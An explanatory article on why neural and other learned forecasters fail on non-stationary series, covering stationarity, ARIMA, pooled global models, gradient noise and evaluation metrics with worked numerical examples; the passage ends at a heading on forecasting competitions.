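# Why learned forecasters fail on non-stationary data

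## What forecasting models assume and how they are trained

Time series forecasting is the prediction of a quantity's future values, such as a share price, a river's level or a shop's daily sales, from its past values. Statisticians and economists long did this with small models, one for each series. A learned forecaster is a neural network or other flexible model trained to minimise forecasting error on a great many examples, often drawn from thousands of series. These models can do very well on large collections of similar series, such as the sales of every product in a supermarket chain. On data whose behaviour changes over time, especially financial data, they often do no better than a weighted sum of recent values or a plain average.

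Researchers disagree about why learned forecasters fail on non-stationary data. Some argue that training on many series gives a network noisy feedback about any single one, while others argue that such training improves forecasts. Others blame the assumption that the process behind the data stays fixed. For markets, some researchers argue that the patterns a model could learn do not last. All of these arguments use the same few technical ideas, and most start with stationarity.

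### The task and the meaning of stationarity

Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, give the standard vocabulary. The forecast origin is the last date with known data, and the horizon $h$ is the number of steps ahead. A forecasting model is a function $g$ with parameters $\theta$ that turns the known values into a prediction:

$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = g(y_1,\dots,y_t;\theta)$$

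A forecast can therefore change because the function receives new values or because someone re-estimates $\theta$, and the difference matters.

A series is stationary if its statistical behaviour does not depend on the date. The usual working definition, weak stationarity, requires a constant mean, a finite variance, and a covariance between two values that depends only on how far apart in time they are. Strong stationarity requires the whole joint distribution of any stretch of values to stay the same when the stretch is shifted in time. A stationary series can still have strong cycles. OTexts' *ARIMA models*, a chapter of the online textbook by Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos, classifies the yearly number of lynx furs traded by the Hudson Bay Company as stationary because its cycles have no fixed length and nobody can predict far ahead when the peaks will occur.

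### Ways of being non-stationary

The best-known non-stationary process is the random walk, in which each value equals the last one plus an unpredictable shock, $y_t = y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$. Its variance grows with every step, which is why *Towards Universal Representation-Based Process Control* (2026) treats such processes, called unit-root processes, as the canonical violation of weak stationarity. If the shocks have a standard deviation of 2, the series will typically be about 10 away from its start after 25 steps and about 20 away after 100. The best forecast is still always the last value, so a model that learns this rule does not need to relearn it. RBC Borealis, the AI research arm of the Royal Bank of Canada, therefore classes random walks as non-stationary only in their joint distribution, while the distribution of the next value given the past stays the same.

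A trend is a long-run rise or fall. When the mean is a function of the date, say 100 plus half a point a month, a forecaster can fit the line by regression and subtract it. A random walk whose shocks have a positive average also climbs, and the two are hard to tell apart on a chart. After a shock, however, the first series returns to its line, while the random walk continues from its new level. The remedy for the random walk is differencing, which means modelling the change from one value to the next. *Yield Curve Forecasting using Machine Learning and Econometrics* (2026) makes the same distinction between the two remedies and uses differencing for its interest-rate data.

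Changing variance (heteroscedasticity) can alter the size of forecast errors without changing the best point forecast, but it still affects training. If shocks are five times larger in a crisis than in quiet years, squared errors from the crisis are about 25 times larger, so a short crisis can outweigh years of calm data in the fit.

A structural break is an abrupt and lasting change in the process that generates a series. *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models* (2026) looks for breaks by sliding windows along a series and recording the largest jumps in level, variance and overall distribution. A break may affect only the level, as when a tax permanently raises a price.

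A conditional shift is a change in how the next value depends on the past. Suppose a series has a mean of 100, and a value of 110 used to be followed by 108. After a conditional shift, 110 might be followed by 98. The mean is still 100, so yearly averages would not show the change, but forecasts based on the old relationship would be wrong. Strictly, a jump in level also changes the distribution of the next value given the past, but the term here covers only changes that remain after accounting for level and scale. *DynaConF* (Liu and Lehrmann, 2022) gives the example of a person's daily posts on a social media platform, which may change because of an illness that the data do not record, or because the platform adds a feature with no precedent.

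Choi, Shook and Dubrawski (2026), in *Non-Stationarity in the Embedding Space of Time Series Foundation Models*, complain that recent work tends to treat non-stationarity as a synonym for distribution shift, even though a random walk involves no explicit shift. This matters in practice because a method that handles one kind of non-stationarity may not help with another.

### An example: a level of 110

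An autoregression (AR) forecasts with a weighted sum of the series' own recent values. The simplest, an AR(1), uses only the last value, and Choi and colleagues write it around its mean $\mu$:

$$y_t = \mu + \phi\,(y_{t-1}-\mu) + \varepsilon_t$$

The coefficient $\phi$ is the fraction of the series' current distance from its mean that remains at the next step. The series is stationary when $\phi$ is between −1 and 1. When $\phi$ equals 1, the mean drops out of the equation and the process is a random walk.

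If the long-run mean is 100, the coefficient is 0.8 and the last value is 110, then the last value is 10 above the mean and the next forecast is 100 + 0.8 × 10 = 108. Each later forecast uses the same formula, with the previous forecast in place of the last value.

| Steps ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1), mean 100 | 108 | 106.4 | 105.1 | 104.1 | 103.3 |
| Random walk | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |

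If the mean is still 100, the autoregression is right and the random walk is too high by 2 at the first step and by 6.7 at the fifth. If the level has moved to 110, the random walk is right and the autoregression wrongly predicts a return to 100. As long as the autoregression's mean stays at 100, its one-step forecasts will be 2 too low on average. We can't tell from the value 110 alone which case holds.

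After the mean moves, the outdated autoregression misses by $(1-0.8^h)$ times the size of the move at horizon $h$. The random walk ignores the pull towards the new mean, so it misses by $(1-0.8^h)$ times the current distance from that mean. Averaged over many dates, the random walk therefore has the smaller squared error at every horizon exactly when the move is larger than the series' standard deviation. The outdated autoregression is still better for smaller moves, which is one reason people do not abandon estimated models at the first sign of change. Neither forecast would be right after a conditional shift that altered the 0.8.

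### Fitting ARIMA to one series

ARIMA models extend the autoregression. The forecaster differences the series $d$ times, then predicts the differenced value $y'_t$ from its last $p$ values and the last $q$ forecast errors:

$$y'_t = c + \phi_1 y'_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p y'_{t-p} + \theta_1\varepsilon_{t-1} + \dots + \theta_q\varepsilon_{t-q} + \varepsilon_t$$

The automatic procedure that OTexts describes first uses repeated statistical tests to choose $d$. Google's daily closing price in 2015 fails the test for stationarity but its daily changes pass, so $d$ is 1. These changes look like pure noise, so the last price is the best forecast. The procedure then tries different values of $p$ and $q$. For each candidate, it finds the coefficients that make the observed data most probable, which is nearly the same as minimising the sum of squared one-step errors over all $T$ observations. It prefers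 candidates that fit well with few coefficients. For Egypt's yearly exports from 1960 to 2017, this produces a model with three weights and a constant.

ARIMA is a local model, meaning its coefficients are estimated from a single series. Hewamalage and colleagues reject the claim, sometimes made, that it has a special ability to handle non-stationary data, because it only differences the series, which anyone can also do before training a network. Differencing lets the forecast level follow the latest value, but the coefficients are still estimated from the whole series, with an error from ten years ago counting as much as one from last week. An undifferenced model fitted to 900 values around 100 followed by 100 values around 110 would have an estimated mean of about 101.

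Differencing does not protect against a conditional shift either. Suppose $\phi$ is 0.8 in the first half of a long series and −0.2 in the second, with the same mean and shocks throughout. Least squares on the whole series gives a coefficient of roughly 0.53, which is too low for the first half and much too high for the second, the half that resembles the future.

### Training a network on many series

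A network's training data come from the same idea of regressing a series on its own past, at a larger scale. The recipe in *Time series clustering based on prediction accuracy of global forecasting models* (2023) is to cut each series into rows, each holding a fixed number of consecutive values and the value that came next, to stack the rows from all the series into one big table, and to fit a single regression to the table. With an input window of 96 values and a target one step ahead, a series of 500 values gives 404 rows, and a thousand such series give 404,000. The network's weights $\theta$ then minimise the average squared error over all of them:

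$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\bigl(y_{i,t+1}-f_\theta(y_{i,t-95},\dots,y_{i,t})\bigr)^2$$

Here $i$ runs over the series, $t$ over the dates and $N$ is the number of rows. In practice, the training program draws small random batches of rows, computes the error on each batch and adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces it, many thousands of times. For longer horizons the target is a window too, and the average also runs over its steps. Practitioners usually difference or rescale the data first, because a network trained on raw levels is poor at predicting values outside the range of its training data.

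The result is a global model, which is one model fitted to many series. Fitting a model this way is called pooling. Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues (2022) stress in *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods* that "global" describes only how the parameters are estimated. A network can also be a local model if it is trained on one series, though a single series seldom has enough values to fit more than a few parameters reliably. Pooling does not mean that the forecast for one series uses the current values of the others. The series share parameters, as *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) puts it.

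The global signal is the error averaged over all series and dates, and it alone determines the weights of a pooled network. The local signal is the series being forecast and its recent values. An ARIMA model gets both its coefficients and its inputs from the local signal, while a trained pooled network gets only its inputs from it.

When the same input precedes different outcomes, the output with the lowest average squared error is the mean of those outcomes. Suppose half the series in a pool return towards 100, as in the example above, and half are random walks. If the input is only the last value, 110, the best forecast is 108 for the first half and 110 for the second. The network's optimal output is 109, which is not the best forecast for any series in the pool. A longer window could separate the two groups, since a series that has returned to 100 many times looks different from one that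 has wandered. But Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, point out that if two series agree in their most recent values, a global model limited to those values must give them the same forecast, whatever their earlier histories. Researchers disagree about how much this limitation hurts accuracy compared with the benefit of a far larger sample.

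Like ARIMA, most learned forecasters assume a fixed rule. Liu and Lehrmann observe that autoregressions and Transformers (networks that weigh parts of their input by their relevance to one another) apply the same parameters to every window, so they assume that the next value depends on the window in the same way on every date. Recurrent networks, which carry a running summary of the entire past, could in principle represent a changing rule, but nothing in their design steers them towards one. According to Liu and Lehrmann, they tend to memorise the changes in the training data without being able to handle new ones.

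### Scoring forecasts on later data

Error in the original units cannot be compared across series, so researchers divide it by the error of something simple. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, introduced the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE. The numerator is the average absolute error of the forecasts. The denominator is the average absolute error, within the training data, of the naive forecast that the next value will equal the last:

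$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{mean}\,|y_{n+h}-\hat{y}_{n+h}|}{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n}|y_t-y_{t-1}|}$$

A lower MASE is better, and a value of 2 means errors about twice as large as those of the naive one-step forecast. A MASE above 1 is not necessarily a failure. On a random walk with normally distributed shocks, the best possible forecast four steps ahead has an expected MASE of about 2, because four shocks have accumulated. The denominator comes from the training data, so a later rise in volatility raises every model's score.

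Work on financial returns mostly uses the out-of-sample R². Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, define it as

$$R^2_{OS} = 1-\frac{\sum_t (r_t-\hat{r}_t)^2}{\sum_t (r_t-\bar{r}_t)^2}$$

where $r_t$ is the return, $\hat{r}_t$ the model's forecast and $\bar{r}_t$ the average of all returns up to the previous period. A positive value means a lower squared error than the historical average and a negative value a higher one. The numbers are small: if the historical average has a mean squared error of 25, an R² of 0.5% corresponds to 24.875. The benchmark has to be stated, because it can make almost any forecast look good. On a price that behaves as a random walk, simply repeating the last price can earn an R² close to 1 against the historical average price, and it earns exactly zero against the last price.

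Both measures are meant for data that come after the training window. A flexible model can fit its training data better by memorising noise, so only unseen data can show whether it has learned a real pattern. In many fields researchers hold out a random sample, but with time series this puts future observations in the training set, including windows from after any break. Hewamalage and colleagues defend random splits for pure autoregressions whose errors are uncorrelated, which can be useful when a series is short. Their defence is weaker when the process generating the data changes, because the test then measures how well a model fills gaps between known periods, not how well it forecasts a new one. Rescaling a series by its overall mean before splitting it also leaks information about the test period into training. Pooling series with misaligned dates can do the same, since one series may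 already cover the pandemic while another stops just before it.

The stricter design, the rolling origin, forecasts from one date, moves the origin forward, and forecasts again, so that the score covers many periods. Researchers must still decide whether to re-estimate the parameters at each origin, as is usual for ARIMA, or to feed new values into a model with fixed weights and retrain it only occasionally, as is more common for networks. After a break, this choice can determine which model scores better. In the example where the level moves to 110, an autoregression refitted every month to the latest 50 values would have a mean near 110 after about four years, while one that kept its original coefficients would still forecast a return to 100.

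## The case that training on many series gives a network noisy feedback

One explanation for the failures of learned forecasters starts from the fact that a network learns only from its forecast errors, which are mostly noise when a series is hard to predict. In its strongest form, the explanation is that a single training example carries almost no information about a weak pattern, and that adding more series often does not make up for this. Series that move together repeat the same noise, and series that behave differently pull the shared weights in different directions. If the pattern also changes over time, waiting for more data does not solve the problem, because the older examples describe a pattern that no longer exists.

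### How much one example can teach

Take a model with a single weight. The outcome is $y=\beta x+\varepsilon$, where $x$ is a predictor such as yesterday's return and $\varepsilon$ is noise, independent of $x$, that no forecaster could foresee. Both have mean 0 and variance 1. The model forecasts $bx$, and training adjusts $b$ using the gradient, which is the slope of the squared error with respect to $b$:

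$$\frac{\partial}{\partial b}(y-bx)^2=-2x(y-bx)=\underbrace{-2(\beta-b)x^2}_{\text{useful}}\;\underbrace{-\,2x\varepsilon}_{\text{random}}$$

Training moves $b$ against the gradient. The useful part of the gradient always moves $b$ towards $\beta$. The random part averages zero, and its standard deviation is 2 no matter how close $b$ is to $\beta$.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.07. The predictor then explains about 0.5% of the variation in $y$, which would be a useful result for stock returns. At $b=0$ the useful part averages 0.14, while the random part has a standard deviation of 2. If $x$ and $\varepsilon$ are normally distributed, a single example moves $b$ in the right direction about 52% of the time, and a batch of 32 examples does so about 65% of the time.

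Averaging $n$ independent examples leaves the useful part unchanged and divides the random part by $\sqrt{n}$, so the ratio between them is $0.07\sqrt{n}$. This ratio reaches 2, the usual threshold for telling an effect from chance, when $n=(2/0.07)^2$, or about 800 examples. That is a little over three years of daily returns, or 67 years of monthly ones. As training proceeds, the useful part shrinks but the random part does not, so reaching the threshold takes more examples. When $b$ has covered half the distance to $\beta$, it takes about 3,300.

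Smaller training steps smooth out the differences between batches, but they cannot remove the noise in the dataset as a whole. The best-fitting weight on $n$ examples typically misses $\beta$ by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which adds about $1/n$ to the expected squared error on new data. Ignoring the predictor adds $\beta^2$, or 0.0049. The fitted weight therefore forecasts worse on average than a weight of zero when there are fewer than about 200 independent examples. A regression with 100 predictors, only one of which matters, needs roughly 20,000 examples to match the forecasts from setting every weight to zero. Networks have far more than 100 weights, but early stopping and similar methods restrain them, so they need less data than their number of weights suggests.

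Experiments on artificial data also support this case. *Benchmarking M-LTSF* (Janssen, Schaller and Rosenhahn, 2025) tested four forecasting models on generated series with a known signal and a chosen amount of noise. Forecasts worsened as the signal-to-noise ratio fell, both with white noise, which is independent from step to step, and with Brownian noise, which is a random walk. The noise affected the inputs as well as the targets, so some of this loss of accuracy would remain even for a perfectly trained model. On synthetic financial series, *FinStressTS* (2026) found that high-capacity networks tended to fit noise specific to the training data, while DLinear, a simple linear model, was less prone to this.

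If a weak pattern takes thousands of examples to learn, the natural response is to collect them from many series, so the points so far don't count against pooling.

### Why 500 series may be worth three

Five hundred shares with one year of daily returns each give about 126,000 rows, far more than 800. But the calculation above assumed independent examples, and shares rise and fall together. Suppose that one predictor, such as an interest rate, is common to all the series, and that the errors of any two series on the same date have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of an average over $N$ such series is $(1+(N-1)\rho)/N$ times that of a single series, so they are worth

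$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent series. For $N=500$ and $\rho=0.3$ this is 3.3. The last row of the table gives the number of dates that the 500 series need in order to supply the 800 or so independent examples.

| Correlation of errors | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent series that 500 are worth | 500 | 83 | 19 | 9.8 | 3.3 |
| Dates needed | 2 | 10 | 42 | 83 | 246 |

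Even a correlation of 0.01 removes five sixths of the benefit of pooling. With a correlation of 0.3, going from 500 to 5,000 series changes almost nothing, because the formula levels off at $1/\rho$. Pooling still cuts the wait from 800 dates to 246, which is a year of daily data but more than 20 years of monthly data. If the relationship between the interest rate and returns changes every few years, it will always change again before the monthly forecaster has learned it.

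This result depends heavily on the predictor being common. When each series has its own predictor, the correlation between the random parts of two series' gradients is the correlation between their predictors times the correlation between their errors. If both are 0.3, the product is 0.09, and the 500 series are equivalent to about 11 independent ones. If the predictors are uncorrelated, the series are equivalent to the full 500. Forecasters can also subtract the average across all series on each date, which removes the shared shock. This works for predicting which shares will do better than others, but not when a common predictor affects every series equally, because the subtraction then removes the predictable part along with the noise.

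Rows from a single series can also repeat the same noise. With a target window of 336 values, neighbouring rows share 335 of them, so one unpredictable jump appears in up to 336 rows. Counting rows therefore makes a dataset look large when it contains only a few separate events.

### What pooling does to series that differ

So far every series has had the same $\beta$. Now take two series that each follow an AR(1) around a mean of zero, with coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1 and noise of equal variance. A model with one shared coefficient $b$, fitted by least squares to both, settles on

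$$b=\frac{\sum_i \phi_i V_i}{\sum_i V_i},\qquad V_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{1-\phi_i^2}$$

where $V_i$ is the variance of series $i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of its noise. The persistent series swings more widely, so its variance is 5.26 against 1.01, and it gets 84% of the weight. The pooled coefficient is about 0.77. *Factor-Augmented Panel Regressions and Variance-Weighted Treatment Effects* (2026) derives the general form of this result for data on many units over time, in which the pooled coefficient is a variance-weighted average of the units' own coefficients.

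Forecasting series $i$ with coefficient $b$ instead of $\phi_i$ adds $(b-\phi_i)^2V_i$ to the expected squared error. This is roughly 45% of the noise variance for the series with coefficient 0.1 and about 9% for the series with coefficient 0.9. A local model fitted to $n$ points of one series adds about $1/n$ of the noise variance, or 1% for 100 points.

Rescaling every series to the same variance before pooling gives the two series equal weight and a pooled coefficient of 0.5. This moves the harm without removing it:

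| Coefficient used | Added error, series with 0.9 | Added error, series with 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, 0.77 | 9% | 45% |
| Pooled after rescaling, 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| Local fit on 100 points | 1% | 1% |

Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2024), in *Forecasting with panel data*, work out the general trade-off for linear models. The extra forecast error from estimating each series separately shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, where $T$ is the length of the series. The extra error from ignoring differences between series remains, however many series there are and however long they run. When the AR(1) coefficients are spread evenly between −0.2 and 0.8, their formula puts this error at about 12% of the noise variance. For more similar series, with coefficients of 0.55 and 0.45, it is about 0.3%, and a local model needs some 300 observations before it does better than the pooled one.

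Pooling has mixed results on real data. Pesaran and colleagues forecast house prices in 362 American metropolitan areas, and pooled estimates had an average squared error 8% lower than local ones. For 187 categories of consumer price inflation, the local forecasts were the worst of all the methods compared in 44% of categories, and the pooled forecasts were the worst in 40%. An intermediate method, which pulls each series' own estimates towards the average of all series, beat the local forecasts in 98% of categories. These results show that pooling does not always harm forecasts, but that it is risky for series unlike the rest. The theory behind them also assumes that the series are independent or nearly so, which shares in one market are not.

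The larger objection to the 0.77 example is that a network can use a different coefficient for each series if its window is long enough to tell them apart. From 96 values, it can estimate an AR(1) coefficient to within about 0.1, which is enough to distinguish a series with a coefficient of 0.9 from one with a coefficient of 0.1. A large network with a long window could therefore forecast both series almost as well as two local models would.

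The objection is much less convincing when the patterns are weak. Suppose half the series have a coefficient of 0.07 and the other half −0.07. The pooled coefficient is zero, so a model with one shared coefficient learns nothing. An estimate from a window of 96 values has an error of about 0.1, so it gets the sign wrong about a quarter of the time. Even a network that made the best possible use of the window would recover only about a third of the predictable variation. A local model fitted to 800 points would recover about three quarters of it on average, if the coefficient stayed the same throughout.

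Park, Kang and Kang (2026), in *Not All Variables Agree*, measured this kind of conflict in a real network. They trained iTransformer, a Transformer that treats each variable as one unit of its input, on seven standard datasets and computed a separate gradient for each variable. On average, 30.6% of the pairs of gradients pointed in opposing directions, so a small training step that reduced the error on one variable would raise it on the other. That is less than the roughly half expected if the gradients were unrelated.

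To find out whether the conflict did any damage, they also trained a separate model for each variable, with the same inputs but a loss that counted only that variable. The separate model was better for 35 of the 64 variables, so sharing hurt slightly more variables than it helped. Datasets with more conflict did not show more harm. The correlation between conflict and harm was −0.29, which is indistinguishable from zero with seven datasets.

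Park and colleagues then trained on groups of two to four variables. Grouping a variable with different ones typically changed its error by 3.5%, while a new random seed changed it by 1.1%. But agreement between gradients did not reliably predict which groupings would help, so opposing gradients are a poor guide to whether pooling does harm. The variables in these datasets are mostly related measurements, such as readings from one weather station, so the result may not carry over to a pool of thousands of unrelated series.

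### Leaving noisy targets out of training

If noise in the targets misleads a network, removing the noisiest targets should help. *Selective Learning for Deep Time Series Forecasting* (2025) tests this idea. Its premise is that uncertain time steps push the weights in random directions, while anomalous ones, such as those during a sensor failure, push them in a consistent but useless direction. The method uses two masks to exclude some of the steps in each target window from the squared error.

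Sliding windows make a network forecast the same value many times in one pass through the data. The uncertainty mask records the latest errors for each value and drops the values whose errors are most spread out. Because the true value is the same each time, the errors are spread exactly as widely as the forecasts, so the mask drops the values for which the network's forecast varies most. It would keep a value that is pure noise if the network consistently forecast the average.

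The anomaly mask compares the network with a much simpler model, usually DLinear, trained on the same data. For each step, it subtracts the simple model's absolute error from the network's and drops the steps with the lowest results. If the network misses a value by 1.0 and the simple model misses it by 3.0, the difference is −2.0 and the mask will probably drop that step, since the network may be memorising an anomaly. If the simple model misses by 0.4, the difference is +0.6 and the mask keeps the step, because the network evidently still has something to learn there. The masks change during training, so a step dropped early can return later.

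The experiments tested six networks on eight datasets, four on electricity transformers and one each on electricity use, exchange rates, weather and influenza-like illness. Masking lowered the error in all 192 combinations of network, dataset and horizon. The mean squared error fell by 37.4% for Informer, an early Transformer for forecasting, and by 15.6% for Crossformer, a later one. The reductions were smaller for more recent designs, at 8.4% for TimesNet, 6.5% for iTransformer and 4.3% for TimeMixer. For PatchTST, they ranged from about 1% to 8% depending on the dataset.

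In ordinary training on one of the transformer datasets, iTransformer's test error began to rise after the third epoch while its training error kept falling, as one would expect when a network has learned what generalises and begun to memorise noise. With the masks, the test error stayed flat and ended 8.1% lower. Dropping the same share of steps at random gave errors at least as high as ordinary training did, so the benefit comes from the choice of steps and not merely from using fewer.

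Other results support the link to noise. On the exchange-rate data, the best setting of the anomaly mask dropped 90% of the target steps. On artificial series with no noise, dropping 10% of the steps with the uncertainty mask raised iTransformer's error from 0.030 to 0.157, while the anomaly mask made almost no difference. The researchers kept each network's original settings and tuned only the masks, so some of the smaller gains may come from the masked versions having extra settings to adjust.

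These experiments are good evidence that noise in the targets makes networks overfit, but they are not evidence about pooling, because the masks choose dates rather than series and the study did not compare a pooled network with local models. A network trained on one long series would also memorise noise, probably sooner, since it would have fewer examples. As it stands, the method is unsuited to training on very large mixed collections, where the program cannot track repeated forecasts of every value.

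The gradient is proportional to the forecast error, so the examples with the largest errors have the most influence on the network's weights. Instead of dropping these examples, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Amortized Predictability-aware Training Framework for Time Series Forecasting and Classification*, sort each batch by error and give the worst groups less weight. They widen the penalised group as training proceeds, because a network eventually learns to fit noisy examples too, and a small error then no longer shows that an example is predictable. Across eleven forecasting models, average errors fell by 2% to 9.8% at long horizons and by 3% to 15.4% at short ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that hard examples can still hold useful information, and that throwing them away can make forecasts worse. This matters for data with structural breaks, since the first examples after a break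 produce large errors and are also the most worth learning from.

### Mixed domains and the generic smoother

The broadest case against pooling concerns models trained on series from every available field. In *Position*, Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue that such models rest on a "category error". They say that text and images have shared meaning (an edge in a photograph, for example, obeys the same optics whether it outlines a cat or a car), but that a time series is only a format. In their view, spikes in a share price, a heart trace and a turbine's vibration have only their shape in common. They argue that a network trained on all of them learns only what they share, and may end up doing little more than a moving average while using far more computation.

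They put this argument in mathematical terms. Each field has its own symmetries, meaning changes that leave the important features of the data intact. Multiplying a series by a constant does little harm to the analysis of returns, but in a heart trace the absolute size of the signal carries medical information. They conclude that no symmetry holds across all fields. Without one, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy can grow exponentially with the length of the series.

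The conclusion is stronger than the premises allow. Their bound on the number of examples is a worst case for a learner that must be able to learn any function. Real series are much more regular, and a network can benefit from tendencies that hold often but not always, such as tomorrow's value being close to today's. Dai and colleagues also point out, correctly, that some physical system could have produced any given sequence of numbers. This matters little for forecasting, because a forecaster needs to know which of the possible continuations are likely.

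The claim about smoothing is hard to test by looking at forecasts. In the example with $\beta=0.07$, the best possible forecast has a standard deviation of 0.07, while the outcome has a standard deviation of about 1, so the forecast would look almost flat when plotted with the outcome. A network that produces nearly flat forecasts for stock returns may have learned nothing or exactly the right amount, and we can tell which only from its error on later data. Dai and colleagues present the collapse into a generic filter as an open hypothesis, supported mainly by earlier work in which the attention mechanism of forecasting Transformers reduced to simple local or periodic averaging.

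They also argue that even a large network with specialised parts, such as one for finance and another for heart traces, may not be able to direct each series to the right part, because the numbers alone may not identify the source. In their example, the history 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 could come from a random walk with upward drift, which would continue to about 6, or from a controlled system approaching a target of 10 according to $x_{t+1}=\alpha x_t+(1-\alpha)\cdot 10$, which would slow down.

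The example does not work as stated. In the controlled system, the distance to the target shrinks by the same factor at every step, so the steps must shrink too. Starting from 1 and 2, the system would continue to about 2.9, 3.7 and 4.4, so the five exact values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are enough to rule it out.

The same point holds if the data are noisy. If independent shocks with a standard deviation of 1 are added to both processes, the history 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 becomes almost equally likely under each. A network that cannot distinguish them should forecast about 5.8, between 6 for the random walk and 5.6 for the controlled system. This adds only about 5% to the error variance in either case. Ten steps ahead, however, the two forecasts are 15 and about 8.5, so their average differs from each by more than 3.

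This averaging can also occur without pooled training, since a local model with only those five values would face the same uncertainty. But a local model usually also has the rest of the series' history, or at least information about which series it is forecasting. A pooled network can have this information too if its window is long enough or if it receives a label for the source. Dai and colleagues accept part of this. They support large models trained on related fields, such as electricity load and road traffic, and they agree that a general model is useful for a new series with almost no history. They object to pooling unrelated fields without identifying each series' field to the network.

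## The case that training on many series improves forecasts

Local models, each fitted to a single series, also learn from noisy errors, and they have far fewer of them to learn from. Many series in business and economics have only a few dozen values, which is too few for a flexible model and often too few to estimate a simple one well. Supporters of pooling argue that one model fitted to a thousand series overfits much less than a thousand models fitted separately, and that this can hold even when the series have little in common.

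### How one function can match many local models

A model with one set of weights would seem to be more limited than a thousand models with a set each. Montero-Manso and Hyndman prove that in forecasting it need not be. A local method such as automatic ARIMA is a fixed procedure. It takes a series $X$, estimates a forecasting rule $A(X)$ from it, and applies that rule to the same series. Together, these steps make a single function:

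$$g(X) = [A(X)](X)$$

The same function $g$ turns any series into a forecast, so a global model that represents $g$ produces exactly the local forecasts. The series do not need to be similar, because $g$ can give different forecasts for different inputs.

Other kinds of regression lack this property. Montero-Manso and Hyndman give the example of predicting ice-cream sales and umbrella sales from temperature alone. On any day the two products have the same input but need different outputs, so no single function can predict both. When the input is each product's own sales history, the inputs differ, so a single function can forecast both.

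The equivalence holds only if the global model's input is long enough to tell the series apart, so Montero-Manso and Hyndman recommend giving global models longer windows than the local models they replace.

The theorem shows that a suitable function exists, but not that training will find it. For a fixed collection, a table that stores one forecast per series would also satisfy the theorem but be useless for new data. The practical case for pooling depends on a second result, about overfitting.

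### Why local fitting overfits more

A model that fits its training data by choosing among many candidates will partly fit the noise, since with enough candidates one of them will match it by luck. Montero-Manso and Hyndman use a standard bound from learning theory to measure the effect. Suppose there are $K$ series, each worth $N$ independent observations, and that the errors lie between 0 and 1. If the training procedure chooses among $M$ candidates, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

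$$E_{\text{new}} < E_{\text{train}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln(2/\delta)}{2NK}}$$

where $E_{\text{train}}$ is the average error on the training data and $E_{\text{new}}$ is the expected error on new data.

A global method chooses one model for the whole collection, so $M$ does not depend on the number of series, $K$. A local method chooses a model for every series. With three candidates per series, it chooses among $3^K$ combinations, so $\ln M$ grows in proportion to $K$. The data from each new series then only just make up for the larger number of combinations. The table shows the square-root term when each series is worth 50 observations, each method has 1,000 candidate models and $\delta$ is 5%.

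| Number of series | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local method | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Global method | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.003 |

A global model can therefore be far more complex than any of the local models before its bound becomes as loose as theirs. For autoregressions, Montero-Manso and Hyndman show that the bounds match when the global model has as many lags as all the local models combined, so one global model with 300 lags has the same bound as a hundred local models with three lags each.

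The bound holds even if the series follow different processes. Their similarity affects only the first term, $E_{\text{train}}$, because one simple model will fit a very mixed collection badly. The series must be independent of one another, however, and Montero-Manso and Hyndman accept that global models lose their guarantee when dependence is heavy, as it is among shares in one market. The bound also applies only to the average over the collection. For a single series, with the same candidates, the local method has the better bound. Comparing bounds is only a heuristic, since a method with a looser bound can still forecast better.

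$E_{\text{new}}$ is the expected error on new data, assuming that the data come from the same processes in the same proportions. This is the most important assumption for non-stationary data. If the processes change, a low training error no longer implies a low error on new data, for either the global or the local method.

### Two similar series with 50 values each

The same trade-off appears in the pooled-coefficient formula. With coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1, pooling did serious damage. Take instead two AR(1) series with coefficients of 0.6 and 0.5, equal noise and 50 values each. Their variances are 1.56 and 1.33 times the noise variance, so the pooled coefficient is

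$$b=\frac{0.6\times1.56+0.5\times1.33}{1.56+1.33}\approx0.554$$

Using 0.554 for both series adds about 0.36% of the noise variance to the average squared error. Estimating $b$ from 100 values adds about another 1%, for a total of roughly 1.4%. Fitting each series separately avoids the mismatch in coefficients, but each fit has only 50 values, so estimation error adds about 2%. Pooling is better here even though neither series has a coefficient of 0.554.

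What decides the crossover is the size of the mismatch relative to the length of the series. If pooling $K$ series adds a mismatch error of $h$, as a fraction of the noise variance, local fits become better once each series is longer than about

$$T^*=\frac{1-1/K}{h}$$

The crossover length is about 140 values for the two series above, and about 280 for a large collection in which half the series have each coefficient. The mismatch grows roughly with the square of the difference between the coefficients, so doubling the difference cuts the crossover length to about a quarter.

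| Values per series | Local fits | Two series pooled | Many series pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.0% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| 140 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| 280 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Dependence between series does less harm here than when all the series share a predictor. When the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the series are still equivalent to about 11 independent ones, which is enough to remove about nine tenths of the estimation error.

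Because of the crossover, pooling may also do better on changing data. If the coefficients shift every 100 observations, a local model that discards outdated data never has 280 values to fit. A pooled model can learn from the recent stretch of every series. This helps only if the series are still similar enough after the shift and someone refits the model soon enough.

### What the forecasting competitions found

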